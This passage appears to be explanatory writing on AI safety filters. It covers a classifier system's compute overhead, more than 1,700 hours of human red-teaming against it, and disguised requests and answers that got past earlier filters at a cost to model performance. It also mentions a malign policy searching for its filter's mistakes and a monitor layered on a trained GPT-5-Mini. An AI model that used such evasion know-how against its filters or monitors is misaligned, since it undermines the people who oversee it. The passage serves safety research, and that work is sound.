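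The new system also used a fortieth as much compute as a version that ran a full classifier on every exchange, which itself used about 50% more than the previous generation of filters. If those earlier filters still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add a little under 1%. Redwood's researchers had expected a similarly small increase for their own task. They thought that a filter built into the writing model would need almost no extra compute, and that if ordinary training made the model reliable 99.9% of the time, the program would seldom have to generate a second sentence.

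The new system's low overhead did not make it less robust. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and answers that had worked against the earlier filters. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Other disguises might reduce performance less.

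These filters cover a narrow set of subjects, which helps explain why they interfere so little with ordinary use. A filter for a property like corrigibility would have to classify almost everything an agent does, and nobody has measured how many harmless actions it would block. The filter also needs its own worst-case training, because an attacker can search for its mistakes, and so could the policy behind it if that policy were malign.

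Filters and trained policies can be combined, but the second layer may add less than the first. Guo and colleagues gave their trained version of GPT-5-Mini a monitor, another copy of the same model that checked each response, and the success rate of human attackers fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. On fixed tests, however, extra safeguards of this kind worked better on the original model than on the trained one. The trained model already resisted most attacks, so the safeguards added little robustness, and they reduced its ability more than they reduced the original model's. Some safeguards lowered both its robustness and its ability.
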